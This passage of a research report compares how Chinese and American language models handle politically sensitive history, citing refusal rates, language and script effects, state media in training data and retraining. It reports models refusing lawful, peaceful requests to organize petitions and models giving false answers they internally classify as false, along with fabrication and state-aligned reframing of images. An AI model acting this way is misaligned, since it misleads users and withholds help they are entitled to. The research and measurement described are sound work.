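|---|---|---|---|---|
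| BaiChuan (China) | 2023 | 60% | 172 | 8% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 36% | about 270 | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 2023 | 32% | about 180 | 18% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 2023 | 10% | about 420 | 9% |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" variant (US) | 2023 | 2.8% | about 320 | not scored |
| GPT-4 (US) | 2023 | about 2% | about 380 | about 10% |
| Llama 2 (US) | 2023 | 1.3% | about 315 | not scored |
| GPT-3.5 (US) | 2023 | 0% | about 515 | 6–7% |
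| GPT-4o (US) | 2025 | 0% | about 980 | 8% |

The Chinese models refused to answer far more often than the American ones. Even ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, refused more than three times as often as any American model.

Answer lengths are harder to interpret because refusals are short and pull the average down. When Pan and Xu excluded refusals, DeepSeek's answers averaged around 400 characters, about the same as GPT-4's, so a short answer is not in itself a sign of censorship. Comparing one model's answers across subjects is more informative. On 30 topics that Pan and Xu considered less sensitive, DeepSeek's answers averaged about 590 characters, nearly one and a half times its average for the whole list. GPT-4o's answers on those topics were only about an eighth longer than its own average.

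The Chinese models differed in accuracy. DeepSeek and Ernie Bot gave far more completely inaccurate answers than the OpenAI models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM gave no more than GPT-4. BaiChuan's figure may understate how often its answers were wrong, because it refused most of the questions and refusals do not count as inaccurate. If the percentages are shares of all replies, about one in five of the answers BaiChuan did give was completely inaccurate.

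Pan and Xu found three patterns in these wrong answers. In *refutation*, the model disputes the question. When they asked about Wei Jingsheng, who spent most of the years from 1979 to 1997 in prison for demanding democracy, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist. It added that everyone should obey the law, and asked for more context. In *avoidance*, the model leaves out the relevant facts, as in the answer about internet censorship that didn't mention the Great Firewall. In *fabrication*, it makes facts up, as when it described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese nuclear scientist. Pan and Xu point out that these answers do most harm to people who know little about the subject. Someone who already knows who Liu was may be testing the model, and learns little new from the answer.

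The Chinese models refused questions about some historical topics more often than others. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, the group that includes June 4, followed by ethnic minorities and protests. It refused very few questions about what Pan and Xu class as tragic historical events, among them the Great Leap Forward, the Cultural Revolution and the siege of Changchun, a city that the Communist army starved into surrender in 1948. The other Chinese models showed much the same order. One likely reason is that the party has published a verdict on some of these events. It condemned the Cultural Revolution in 1981, so companies have an approved account to teach their models.

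### Testing other explanations

Chinese and American developers work under different laws, but they also train their models on different text and sell to different customers, and the Chinese developers may have less computing power or expertise. Pan and Xu ran three comparisons to test whether these other differences could explain the refusals.

The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as expected if Chinese text were the cause. But the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models, so the language of the question can't account for the whole gap.

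This does not rule out the training data as a cause, because a model can carry what it learned from Chinese text into its English answers. The questions are also worded differently in the two languages. The Chinese question about 1989 uses the phrase "June Fourth incident", while the English one uses "protests and massacre". For the famine around 1960, the Chinese question uses the official phrase "three years of difficulty". Harsher English wording could increase refusals in English and make the effect of language look smaller than it is.

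Other tests differ on whether a model's answers change with the language of the question. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which covered about 30 topics with more than 100 prompts, reports almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's status to 17 models and passed an answer only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. Ko found that some Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese. DeepSeek passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, and Kimi passed two in Chinese and one in English.

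Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, suggests that the companies deliberately aim Beijing's message at English speakers. The scores can't show intent, and with ten questions, Kimi's difference of one could easily be chance. A simpler explanation for DeepSeek's result is that Ko asked the Chinese questions in traditional characters, so the model may have drawn on training data written in Taiwan. Pan and Xu could not have seen such an effect because they used simplified characters.

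The 30 topics include Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution, the famine, China's law against domestic violence and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Chinese models refused questions on the less sensitive topics much less often than the rest, and the gap between their refusal rates and those of the American models was smaller on these topics. If the Chinese models refused because they were technically weaker or more cautious in general, they should have refused both kinds of question about as often, so general weakness can't be the main reason.

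Missing training data could still explain the refusals, because of how Pan and Xu chose the 30 topics. They began with their own judgment, then searched Baidu, a censored search engine, to confirm that information on each topic was available. A model trained only on the censored Chinese internet would therefore have had more training data on these 30 topics than on the other 115. The list of phrases counted as refusals also includes "I do not know", so some of the recorded refusals may come from models that lacked the information.

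Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before the Interim Measures took effect on August 15, 2023. It refused 10% of the questions, while the three later Chinese models refused 32% to 60%. American models' refusal rates changed little over the same period. The timing is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but the evidence comes from a single early model, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain why it refused less.

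The researchers do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the gap. No one can randomly assign developers to countries, and Chinese and American companies differ in data, staff and customers as well as law. The researchers also did not compare any one company's models before and after the rules, which would have held most of those other differences constant.

### Changing only the country

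Liu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing each model with itself. They tested ten models, most of them current in 2026, with 216 political requests from an imaginary ordinary citizen. All the requests were lawful and peaceful. They varied in three ways:

- **Place.** A request about a new minimum-wage policy, for example, named Guangzhou and Wuhan, or Lyon and Marseille, or the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale.
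- **Potential for collective action.** The citizen wanted either to organize other people, for instance in a petition or a sit-in, or to write an essay alone.
- **Political direction.** The citizen either supported or opposed the government's policy.

The place made the largest difference. These are the refusal rates in English:

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
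| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi offered a practical plan when asked to help with a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and directed the user to official channels. The model was evidently able to help organize a petition, and the activity was equally harmless in both cases.

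Organizing also raised the Chinese models' refusals more than opposing the government did, by 27 percentage points compared with 15. The models refused 59.7% of the requests that involved bringing people together and 32.6% of the solitary ones. Even when citizens wanted to rally *in favor of* the government, the models refused 53.7% of the time. For non-political events such as a charity book drive, organizing raised refusals by only about eight points. Liu and colleagues took the distinction between opinion and organizing from research on Chinese social media, where censors leave much criticism online but delete posts that could bring people into the streets.

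But the models were less selective than those censors. They refused 42% of the requests to write criticism that involved no organizing. In a separate test, three of the four Chinese models correctly labeled such criticism as involving no mobilization 95% of the time, so they could recognize the distinction but did not act on it. Results also varied widely between companies. DeepSeek's refusals varied enormously with the place a request concerned, but hardly at all with whether it involved organizing. Doubao refused 61% of the requests even when they concerned a foreign democracy.

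Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the Chinese models in Chinese. The effect of organizing stayed nearly the same, but explicit refusals depended much less on the place. The gap between China and a foreign democracy fell from 62 points to 18, partly because the models deflected more often, for instance by pointing to official channels or hedging until little help remained. They deflected in 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. If deflections count as failures to help, the gap in Chinese rises to 32 points. These figures are provisional because two AI reviewers coded the answers and people have yet to check the full set.

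A direct comparison of the two countries' models gave a much weaker result. Liu and colleagues matched 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging an election, with 58 non-political ones of similar severity. Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and American models 64.7%. For the non-political requests, the figures were 100% and 94.3%. The gap between countries was 18 percentage points wider for political requests. But when the researchers divided the eight models into two groups of four in every possible way, 17 of the 70 arrangements produced a difference at least that large. The difference disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded, so whether Chinese models look unusually restrictive can depend on which American models they are compared with.

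None of these requests concerns the past, so the percentages can't be applied to questions about history. But with those questions too, the name of the country alone can probably change a model's behavior, and models probably deflect more in Chinese. The importance of organizing may also help explain why the models in Pan and Xu's study refused questions about democratic movements far more often than questions about famine. The 1989 protests are history, but they are also an example of people organizing against the government.

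### How far the newer models differ

Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, studied whether current models will write social media posts that spread state propaganda. As a check, they also requested posts based on 50 harmless facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, and on 50 well-founded statements critical of China. One of the critical statements was that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. They made each request in English in four different ways and counted the posts that kept the statement at full strength:

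| Model | Harmless facts | Statements critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 90% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |

GLM 5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai, wrote these posts more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Rates differed by 23 points between two models from the same company, DeepSeek. For Kimi K3, a filter run by its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 critical requests. Without those requests, Kimi would still have written only about one post in three, so the filter explains only part of the drop. A model that declines to write a post about an event may still describe the event when asked.

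Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, comes closer to questions about history. He paired 32 prompts about subjects sensitive in China with similar ones about other countries. For example, he matched Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, where soldiers killed four students during a protest. He tested 46 models and got usable results from 38.

Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B both censored the Chinese subjects 74 percentage points more often than the parallels. The difference was nine points for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and practically zero for one version of DeepSeek V3. Most American models showed little or no difference, but Amazon's Nova showed a difference of 38 points. In an earlier trial with only eight pairs, the difference for Kimi K2 was 88 points, which is a good reason to distrust small tests, including Ko's.

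Frank also put 16 prompts in Chinese to successive versions of Qwen. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four of them. The two Qwen3.5 models he tested, from February 2026, refused none, but their answers averaged 5 out of 5 on a scale of how closely they followed the party's line. Their answers about the foreign parallels scored around 1. There were few prompts, and another AI model gave the scores, but the contrast is large.

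Human reviewers checked four other models' answers in Chinese. They judged as accurate 88% of the answers from GLM-4, an older Z.ai model, and 34% of those from a small Microsoft model that mostly evaded the questions. They found propaganda in 94% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 78% of those from a small version of DeepSeek R1. Naseh and colleagues had found the small R1 models almost uncensored, but they asked their questions in English.

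### Regulation, data or market

Lack of knowledge can't explain why a model answers questions in one language and refuses them in another, though it does explain some wrong answers. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from Z.ai, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's prompts in English but refused to discuss Tiananmen and Hong Kong in Chinese. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* describes Chinese open-weight models as useful for research on lie detection because their developers trained them to censor political subjects, so they may give false answers despite having learned the correct information. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders (2026)* identifies a pattern of internal activity in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to agreement with the Chinese government. This is consistent with R1's censorship when it ran without DeepSeek's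 filters.

Training data can make a model more likely to refuse requests about a subject, even when the data also contains the facts. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the same requests about other places, though no Chinese regulator had approved these models. Their training text may associate politics in China with danger, or their developers may have made them cautious because the police could arrest some users. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* likewise reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1 both refused political content with little or no harmful intent. Whatever the cause, it probably affects Chinese models too, in which case regulation does not explain all of their 62-point gap.

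The most direct evidence that regulation affects the models' answers is the regulator's report on the 2025 campaign against AI misuse, which Pan and Xu quote. According to the report, companies including 360 improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive content, and BaiChuan, whose early model had refused the most questions, stopped using "questionable data sources". The report does not identify those sources, but it shows that officials can change a model's training data as well as its output. Regulation and training data are therefore not fully separate explanations.

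Regulation should also have its clearest effect where Chinese rules demand something that companies elsewhere do not. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on 2,303 Chinese-language questions, with legal experts correcting the AI judges. Five of the 11 foreign models met the Chinese standard, and Claude 4.5, at 98.3%, scored slightly higher than Qwen3. American companies also try to prevent much of the content that China prohibits, such as discrimination and commercial wrongdoing. The Chinese models' lead was largest on "core socialist values" and on questions about China's constitution, where foreign developers have no comparable duty. A model can also comply by refusing to answer, so a high score does not mean it gave Beijing's view.

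Market demand is the least tested of the three explanations. Pan and Xu's results on less sensitive topics show that Chinese companies do not build more cautious products in general, but their customers could still want caution on politics. Differences among Chinese companies show that the law leaves room for commercial choices. Z.ai works under the same rules as DeepSeek, yet its GLM 5.2 wrote 92% of the posts critical of China. A company that wants foreign customers can leave its model fairly open in English and restrict it in Chinese, or rely on filters in its domestic service. GLM-Z1's behavior fits such a strategy, though the company has not confirmed having one.

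Z.ai's record also weakens Pan and Xu's third comparison. The company, formerly called Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and helped create ChatGLM, the early model that refused few questions. Its later models were also among the most open in these tests, although it released them after the rules took effect. ChatGLM's low refusal rate in 2023 may therefore have depended as much on who built it as on when it was built.

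## What happens when Chinese open-weight models are used abroad

When a company publishes a model, its service filters stay on its servers, but restrictions from post-training are part of the model's weights and are published with them. A developer in another country can run the model without any connection to China, and it will still tend to answer questions about 1989 the way its makers trained it to. Liu and colleagues point out that these restrictions also carry over to versions that other developers adapt. If a developer trains the model further on insurance claims, for example, nothing in those claims would change its answers about 1989.

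Alibaba's Qwen models seem to be censored both within the model and by a separate layer outside it. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes tests from May 2025 by SpeechMap, a public project that records which subjects chatbots will discuss. The downloadable Qwen3 models censored a broad range of topics critical of China. Qwen-Max, which Alibaba sells as a service, also returned many error messages, which SpeechMap attributes to the outside layer. A foreign company that downloads Qwen avoids only that layer, much as *R1dacted* found with DeepSeek's R1.

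Chinese law may not require any of this for exported models, since the anoni.net community found no provision in the Interim Measures about publishing weights. But building a separate model for foreigners, like running a separate service, would be extra work for the company.

### Who uses the models, and why

Developers around the world share open-weight models through Hugging Face, an American website. *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (Wang, 2026), an article for a Chinese state news portal, gives the website's download counts for 2026. By August, Alibaba's Qwen models had about 2,045 million downloads, Google's models had 418 million and Meta's had 227 million. The counts exclude downloads from ModelScope, a Chinese platform, so they presumably miss much of the use inside China.

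Alibaba claims more, with over 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives (models that other developers have adapted from Qwen). The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face counted only 151,448 derivatives. The two download figures may both be right, since Alibaba's is cumulative and Hugging Face's covers one year on one platform. Neither measures how many people use Qwen, because a company may download the same file thousands of times as it starts new servers, or download it once and serve a million customers.

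American companies including Airbnb and Uber use Qwen, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026). Axios attributes the spread of Chinese models partly to their low prices combined with high capability. The weights are also free, and developers can adapt them to an industry or a language, or compress them to run on a personal computer. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition.

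ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that censorship has not put foreign customers off, although some observers expected it to. This is unsurprising, because a company whose assistant books holidays will rarely get a question about the Chinese army. The censorship harms other people, such as a student who uses a homework app without knowing which model it runs on.

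### What Qwen omits

In 2019, a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China set off months of mass protests in Hong Kong. The police used tear gas and rubber bullets and arrested thousands of people. On October 2, 2026, CBS News reported on research showing that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of these protests. It also described Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". Foreign reporters covered the Hong Kong protests daily and in detail, so a shortage of text about them probably does not explain the omission.

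Two companies have published figures for recent Qwen models. Interpretic AI asked Qwen3.8-27B Pan and Xu's 145 questions in Chinese, and another AI model judged 98 of its answers to the 113 most sensitive questions (87%) to be censored. Interpretic has a reason to stress the model's faults because it publishes a modified version. It does not identify the judging model or mention any human checks in its description of the test.

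Aleph Alpha, a German company, wrote 967 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and internet censorship. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) summarizes the results. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5, from the American company Anthropic, and 92% for Mistral Small, from France. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused to answer about two thirds of the questions. Aleph Alpha sells AI to European governments as an alternative to foreign systems, so it benefits when Chinese models do badly. Academic studies without that commercial interest found a similar pattern, although their figures are not directly comparable.

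The slant can also affect answers to questions unrelated to China. When Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the model gave a fairly balanced account of American conditions but ended by defending China's approach to governing the internet. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), examined this effect with questions about other countries' politics, human rights and minorities. Kimi switched to the Chinese Communist Party's messaging in about one in three answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four. Some answers left out the country in question altogether. Foreign users may therefore be given Beijing's positions when they ask about the history of their own country.

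### The same questions in different languages

SpeechMap also asked several Chinese models 50 questions on subjects sensitive in China. It asked them in English, Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as a control. An AI model classified the responses as complete answers, evasions or refusals. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, analyzed the results for DeepSeek R1-0528, the May 28, 2025 update of R1.

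In Chinese, DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, gave complete answers to 52% of the questions. The original R1, released a month later, gave complete answers to 30%, and R1-0528 gave one complete answer (2%). Most of R1-0528's other replies evaded the question with official phrases, such as calling Tibet "an inalienable part of China". The original R1 also used such phrases, but more often it tried to cover the subject while omitting particular facts.

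In English, R1-0528 was fairly open, slightly more so than the original R1. Its answers on foreign affairs also differed by language. When China Media Project asked in English about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, the model answered in detail. In Chinese, it replied in the style of a foreign ministry statement that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States. Territorial claims were an exception to the openness in English. Both versions of R1 answered that Arunachal Pradesh, which India governs, had belonged to China since ancient times.

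China Media Project suggests that DeepSeek's fame led to the tighter restrictions. The company's founder met China's premier in January 2025 and attended a meeting with Xi Jinping in February. By the end of February, 72 local governments had adapted its models for their services, and officials who rely on a model have more reason to care what it writes. This may explain the drop from 30% to 2%, but the earlier drop from 52% to 30% came before DeepSeek was famous. R1 differs from V3 mainly in its further training, which may have made it less open before officials took a special interest.

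SpeechMap found a similar order in the Qwen3 models, with censorship most thorough in Chinese, also present in English, and patchy in Finnish. This fits what Naseh and colleagues suggested, that DeepSeek put more effort into censoring some languages than others. The CEIAS experiment also found a difference between languages, with substantial party framing in 24% of answers in English and 59% in Mandarin.

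But asking in English does not always produce a more open answer. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) examined how a newer Qwen model handles questions about China that are not considered sensitive. According to Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, the model's English answers followed official narratives more closely than its answers in Chinese or Danish. One English answer blamed negative opinion abroad on misinformation, misunderstanding and "deliberate smearing". Lingua Sinica sees preliminary evidence that Alibaba prioritizes persuading English speakers. Alternatively, English questions about China's image may resemble those foreign journalists ask officials, and the model may be imitating the officials' replies. The answers alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

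### From refusal to reframing

Newer models can also describe pictures, which gives them another way to misstate the past. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine such open-weight models, seven from China, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. They collected 200 images on ten topics, including the Hong Kong protests, Xinjiang and historical events, and asked the models in Chinese and English to describe them. They also named 52 people or events, without showing a picture, and asked the models to introduce each one. Together with further tests on altered images, this produced 21,708 responses.

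The researchers scored refusals separately from what they call *state-aligned framing*, in which an answer advances the government's account of the subject. Most of these answers replaced the sensitive subject with a harmless one. They described a column of tanks near Tiananmen as a "military parade" that conveyed national pride, and a detention center in Xinjiang as a school for vocational skills. In this report's terms, these answers are soft censorship. In this study, software that searched for phrases such as "I cannot" detected 73% of the refusals but less than 5% of the reframed answers.

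Reframing became more common over four generations of Qwen, while refusals became rarer overall:

| Model | Refused | Gave official framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Reframing rose steeply and steadily across the four models. The fall in refusals, which can alert users to censorship, is less clear because the rate more than doubled again in the latest model. The models also differ in size, and the last has a different architecture. Their typical answers grew from about 200 characters to about 800, which leaves more room for a slanted sentence. Still, in Frank's text-only tests, two Qwen3.5 models similarly refused nothing and followed the party's line closely.

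Language had a large effect in every model. Across the study, 16.0% of the answers in Chinese had official framing, compared with 5.9% in English. For the two models from outside China, the figures were 6.4% and 1.6%. Chinese regulators had not shaped those two models, so some of the effect of language probably comes from censorship bias in Chinese training text.

Chinese models gave official framing in 12.9% of answers, compared with 4.0% for the two non-Chinese models. The ratio was about three to one when scored by the main judge, Claude Opus 4.7, but about 1.6 to one when scored by a second AI judge and a panel of human experts. With only two non-Chinese models in the comparison, the difference is not statistically secure. The gap was about 12 percentage points on sensitive images but only three on harmless ones, such as the official portrait of Mao, which is a stronger sign of deliberate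 training. As with Pan and Xu's less sensitive topics, this contrast makes general weakness in the models an unlikely cause.

The human experts often disagreed about what counts as official framing. The main judge also missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts identified, so the true rates may be considerably higher.

The models also failed through simple lack of ability. About 85% of all answers lacked at least one important fact or got something wrong, and the models from outside China did even worse than the Chinese ones. That is mostly because the researchers asked the models to describe a picture, not to give its history. The researchers therefore looked at how the answers failed. Among the faulty answers with official framing, 57% invented or relabeled facts, compared with 13% of the other faulty answers.

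Whether a model recognizes the subject seems to affect censorship more than how clearly the image shows it. When the researchers named a person or event in words, 36.5% of the answers had official framing and another 25% were refusals. With a picture of the same subjects, only 9.8% had official framing, perhaps because small models fail to recognize many faces and places. A silhouette made from a photograph of the 1989 hunger strikers still led to official framing in nine of 54 attempts, while silhouettes of a cat and a child never did.

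### Whether the models have the facts

The description of Qwen as having "no memory" of Tiananmen appears to be wrong for at least one version. If it were right, a developer abroad could do little except teach the model the history. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses 90 questions about 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, Hong Kong and the Great Leap Forward, chosen because Qwen3-32B usually answered them with falsehoods but sometimes answered correctly. The researchers compared each answer with a list of facts supplied by a model without such censorship, and counted how many facts the answer stated and how many it contradicted.

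A model that never learned about an event might guess one fact correctly, but it would be unlikely to produce several specific, correct ones. The correct answers therefore show that Qwen3-32B has at least some of the information. They don't by themselves show that it *withholds* this information the rest of the time. Its training text probably contained both the official account of these events and others, and a model that chooses words partly at random might reproduce either.

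Another result makes this innocent explanation less likely. When asked to classify their own answers as true or false, the models were almost as accurate as an uncensored model. So in many cases Qwen gave a false answer and then correctly classified it as false. The researchers also made three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5, considerably more truthful without teaching them any new facts. All three had previously scored below 30% for honesty. The published examples are in English, the language in which R1-0528 had looked fairly open in SpeechMap's test. That test was easier to pass because it counted an answer as complete if it contained enough information to address the question, rather than checking it against a list of facts.

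The researchers chose the 90 questions because the model sometimes answered them correctly, so the result cannot be extended to everything that Chinese models omit, such as local protests that censors quickly erased from the internet. Companies also differ. Models from Z.ai, Xiaomi and Moonshot gave mostly honest answers to these questions, although Moonshot's Kimi often inserted party messaging in the CEIAS experiment.

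### What retraining changes

Foreign developers can try to recover facts censored from a model's answers. In February 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer the questions R1 evaded and named for the year of the American Declaration of Independence. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that when outside groups trained R1 further on factual answers to the suppressed questions, the resulting versions refused fewer political questions and kept their ability to reason. This fits the evidence that much of the knowledge was already in the model, since a few corrective examples could hardly supply all of it.

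Retraining a model changes only that copy. People who use DeepSeek's own service, or one of the many apps that run the original R1, get the same answers as before. Most of Qwen's derivatives were probably made for a particular industry or language, and their makers had no reason to test them on Chinese history.

Two companies have recently reported large reductions in censorship in modified Qwen models. In Interpretic's version of Qwen3.8-27B, censored answers fell from 98 to four out of 113. Hirundo, which modifies open-weight models for businesses, tested a Qwen model for programmers with 500 questions of its own and reduced the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda from 46.6% to 4.0%. Both companies tested their own products, and the anoni.net community had found no independent replication and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team by November 1, 2026. Interpretic cautions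 that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct.

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) examined "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, which people in Taiwan might install to get an account of 1989 or of the island's status without Beijing's framing. These versions no longer refused to answer, but they kept a bias about Taiwan that depended on whether the user wrote in simplified or traditional characters. Refusal is a fairly distinct behavior that developers can remove, but a slant that changes with the script is more likely censorship bias, which can affect any sentence the model writes about the subject.

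It is also not obvious what the corrected answer should be. The same paper notes that treating "Taiwan" as a sovereign state distinct from the Republic of China, the island's official name, means taking a side in Taiwan's domestic debate. A company that retrains a model has to choose the wording for everyone who uses its version.

Restrictions may also spread to models that do not descend from a Chinese one, through distillation, the method behind DeepSeek's small R1 models. Aleph Alpha found the Chinese Communist Party's line in 17% of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American chipmaker Nvidia. It blames the training data, in which DeepSeek and Qwen models had written about 3,500 of 9.3 million examples. Because that is only about one example in 2,700, Jarvis AI is right to treat the explanation as Aleph Alpha's interpretation. In Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI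 models can be undone, new research shows*, Cyril Gorlla, whose San Francisco company CTGT trained a model from a DeepSeek model to study such inheritance, says there is widespread uncertainty about whether these traits transfer. Experiments by Naseh and colleagues suggest that they do so only if enough of the training examples are political. Unless many of the 3,500 examples dealt with Chinese politics, Nemotron's slant probably came from somewhere else in its training text.

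## How Chinese state media shapes the answers of American models

On February 24, 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, two employees of Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, asked it 14 questions about China. Each employee asked every question in English, in traditional Chinese characters and in simplified ones. According to Radio Free Asia's *What happens when ChatGPT meets censorship?*, ChatGPT called the Tiananmen killings a "massacre" in English. Its answer in traditional characters described a "political demonstration", and its answer in simplified characters described "a political crisis" and gave a lower death toll.

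ChatGPT also explained the famine that began in 1959 differently depending on the language and script. In English and in traditional characters, it mentioned that the state had taken too much grain from the peasants. In simplified characters, it blamed the poor harvests on heavy investment in industry. Five of the six answers, including some in English, also blamed droughts, floods or insects, as the government does. The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng checked this explanation with the national weather service and found that the weather in those years had been normal.

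The pattern did not hold for questions about the detention camps in Xinjiang. Those answers gave more detail about forced labor and physical abuse in simplified characters than in traditional ones. The test collected only two answers per question in each script, so some of the differences may be chance, and that version of ChatGPT is long out of date. But the test raised a question that still matters, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China and no Chinese regulator approves its answers.

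### How the language of a question can change the answer

A model can follow the party line in Chinese but not in English without anyone instructing it to. If a user asks about 1989 in simplified Chinese, the most similar training text is also in simplified Chinese, and people in mainland China wrote most of it under censorship. The answer is then more likely to use wording typical of that text. A question in English makes the wording of English-language newspapers and books more likely.

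Western sources also shape the answers of American models. Yun-Nung Chen, a computer scientist at National Taiwan University, told Radio Free Asia that ChatGPT's English answers naturally reflect a Western point of view because that view is more common in its English training data.

A model uses the same parameters for all languages, so some of what it learns in one carries over to others. This happens more easily between languages that share *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. Many simplified Chinese characters have different computer codes from their traditional forms, so a model's answers to the same sentence in the two scripts can reflect different parts of its training text.

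This explains the 2023 answers only if American models are trained on text shaped by the Chinese state, and on enough of it to change what they write. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and five other social scientists tested both points in six linked studies, which *Nature* published in May 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*.

### State text in the training data

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues began with a public collection called CulturaX. It comes from the Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion web pages that many developers use. The researchers compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with two sets of state-coordinated media:

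- About 531,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that followed a script from the central government. Commercial newspapers printed these scripts as well as party ones.
- About 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

The researchers used software to find five-word sequences that a web page shared with one of these articles, and to score the overlap from 0 to 1. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match, and chose this low threshold because web pages also contain menus and advertisements. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other 95%.

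About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% matched, depending on the name. Some of this text concerns the past, since the leaders included Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful politician in 1989. Documents about soccer and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

The researchers also report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to one. This comparison is uneven because they identified Wikipedia pages by web address but looked for state text on any website. When they searched for Wikipedia's text on any website too, the ratio was still 12 to one.

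Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's, a machine manufacturer's and one for reading novels. In UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say*, one of the researchers describes how official phrases pass through newspapers, apps and reposts until they look like ordinary information. A developer therefore can't remove most of this text by excluding official websites. But most of the matching documents share only passages with a state article, and some of these passages are stock phrases on a page about something else.

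To find out whether commercial models had been trained on such text, the researchers tested what the models had memorized. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending, allowing for small differences. A model can rarely reproduce the ending of a phrase that appeared only once or twice in its training data.

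Three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. One model exactly reproduced a slogan about the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds". The state phrases were no more predictable than the others, so easy guesses don't explain the result. The models could also complete some randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles, which suggests that their training data included whole articles as well as slogans.

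### Adding state news to Llama 2

Having seen state text does not mean that a model's answers reflect it. An ideal test would train one large commercial model with this text and one without it, but that would be far too expensive. The researchers instead took a small version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and gave copies of it extra pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

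- news that the government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same years
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX that matched neither kind of news.

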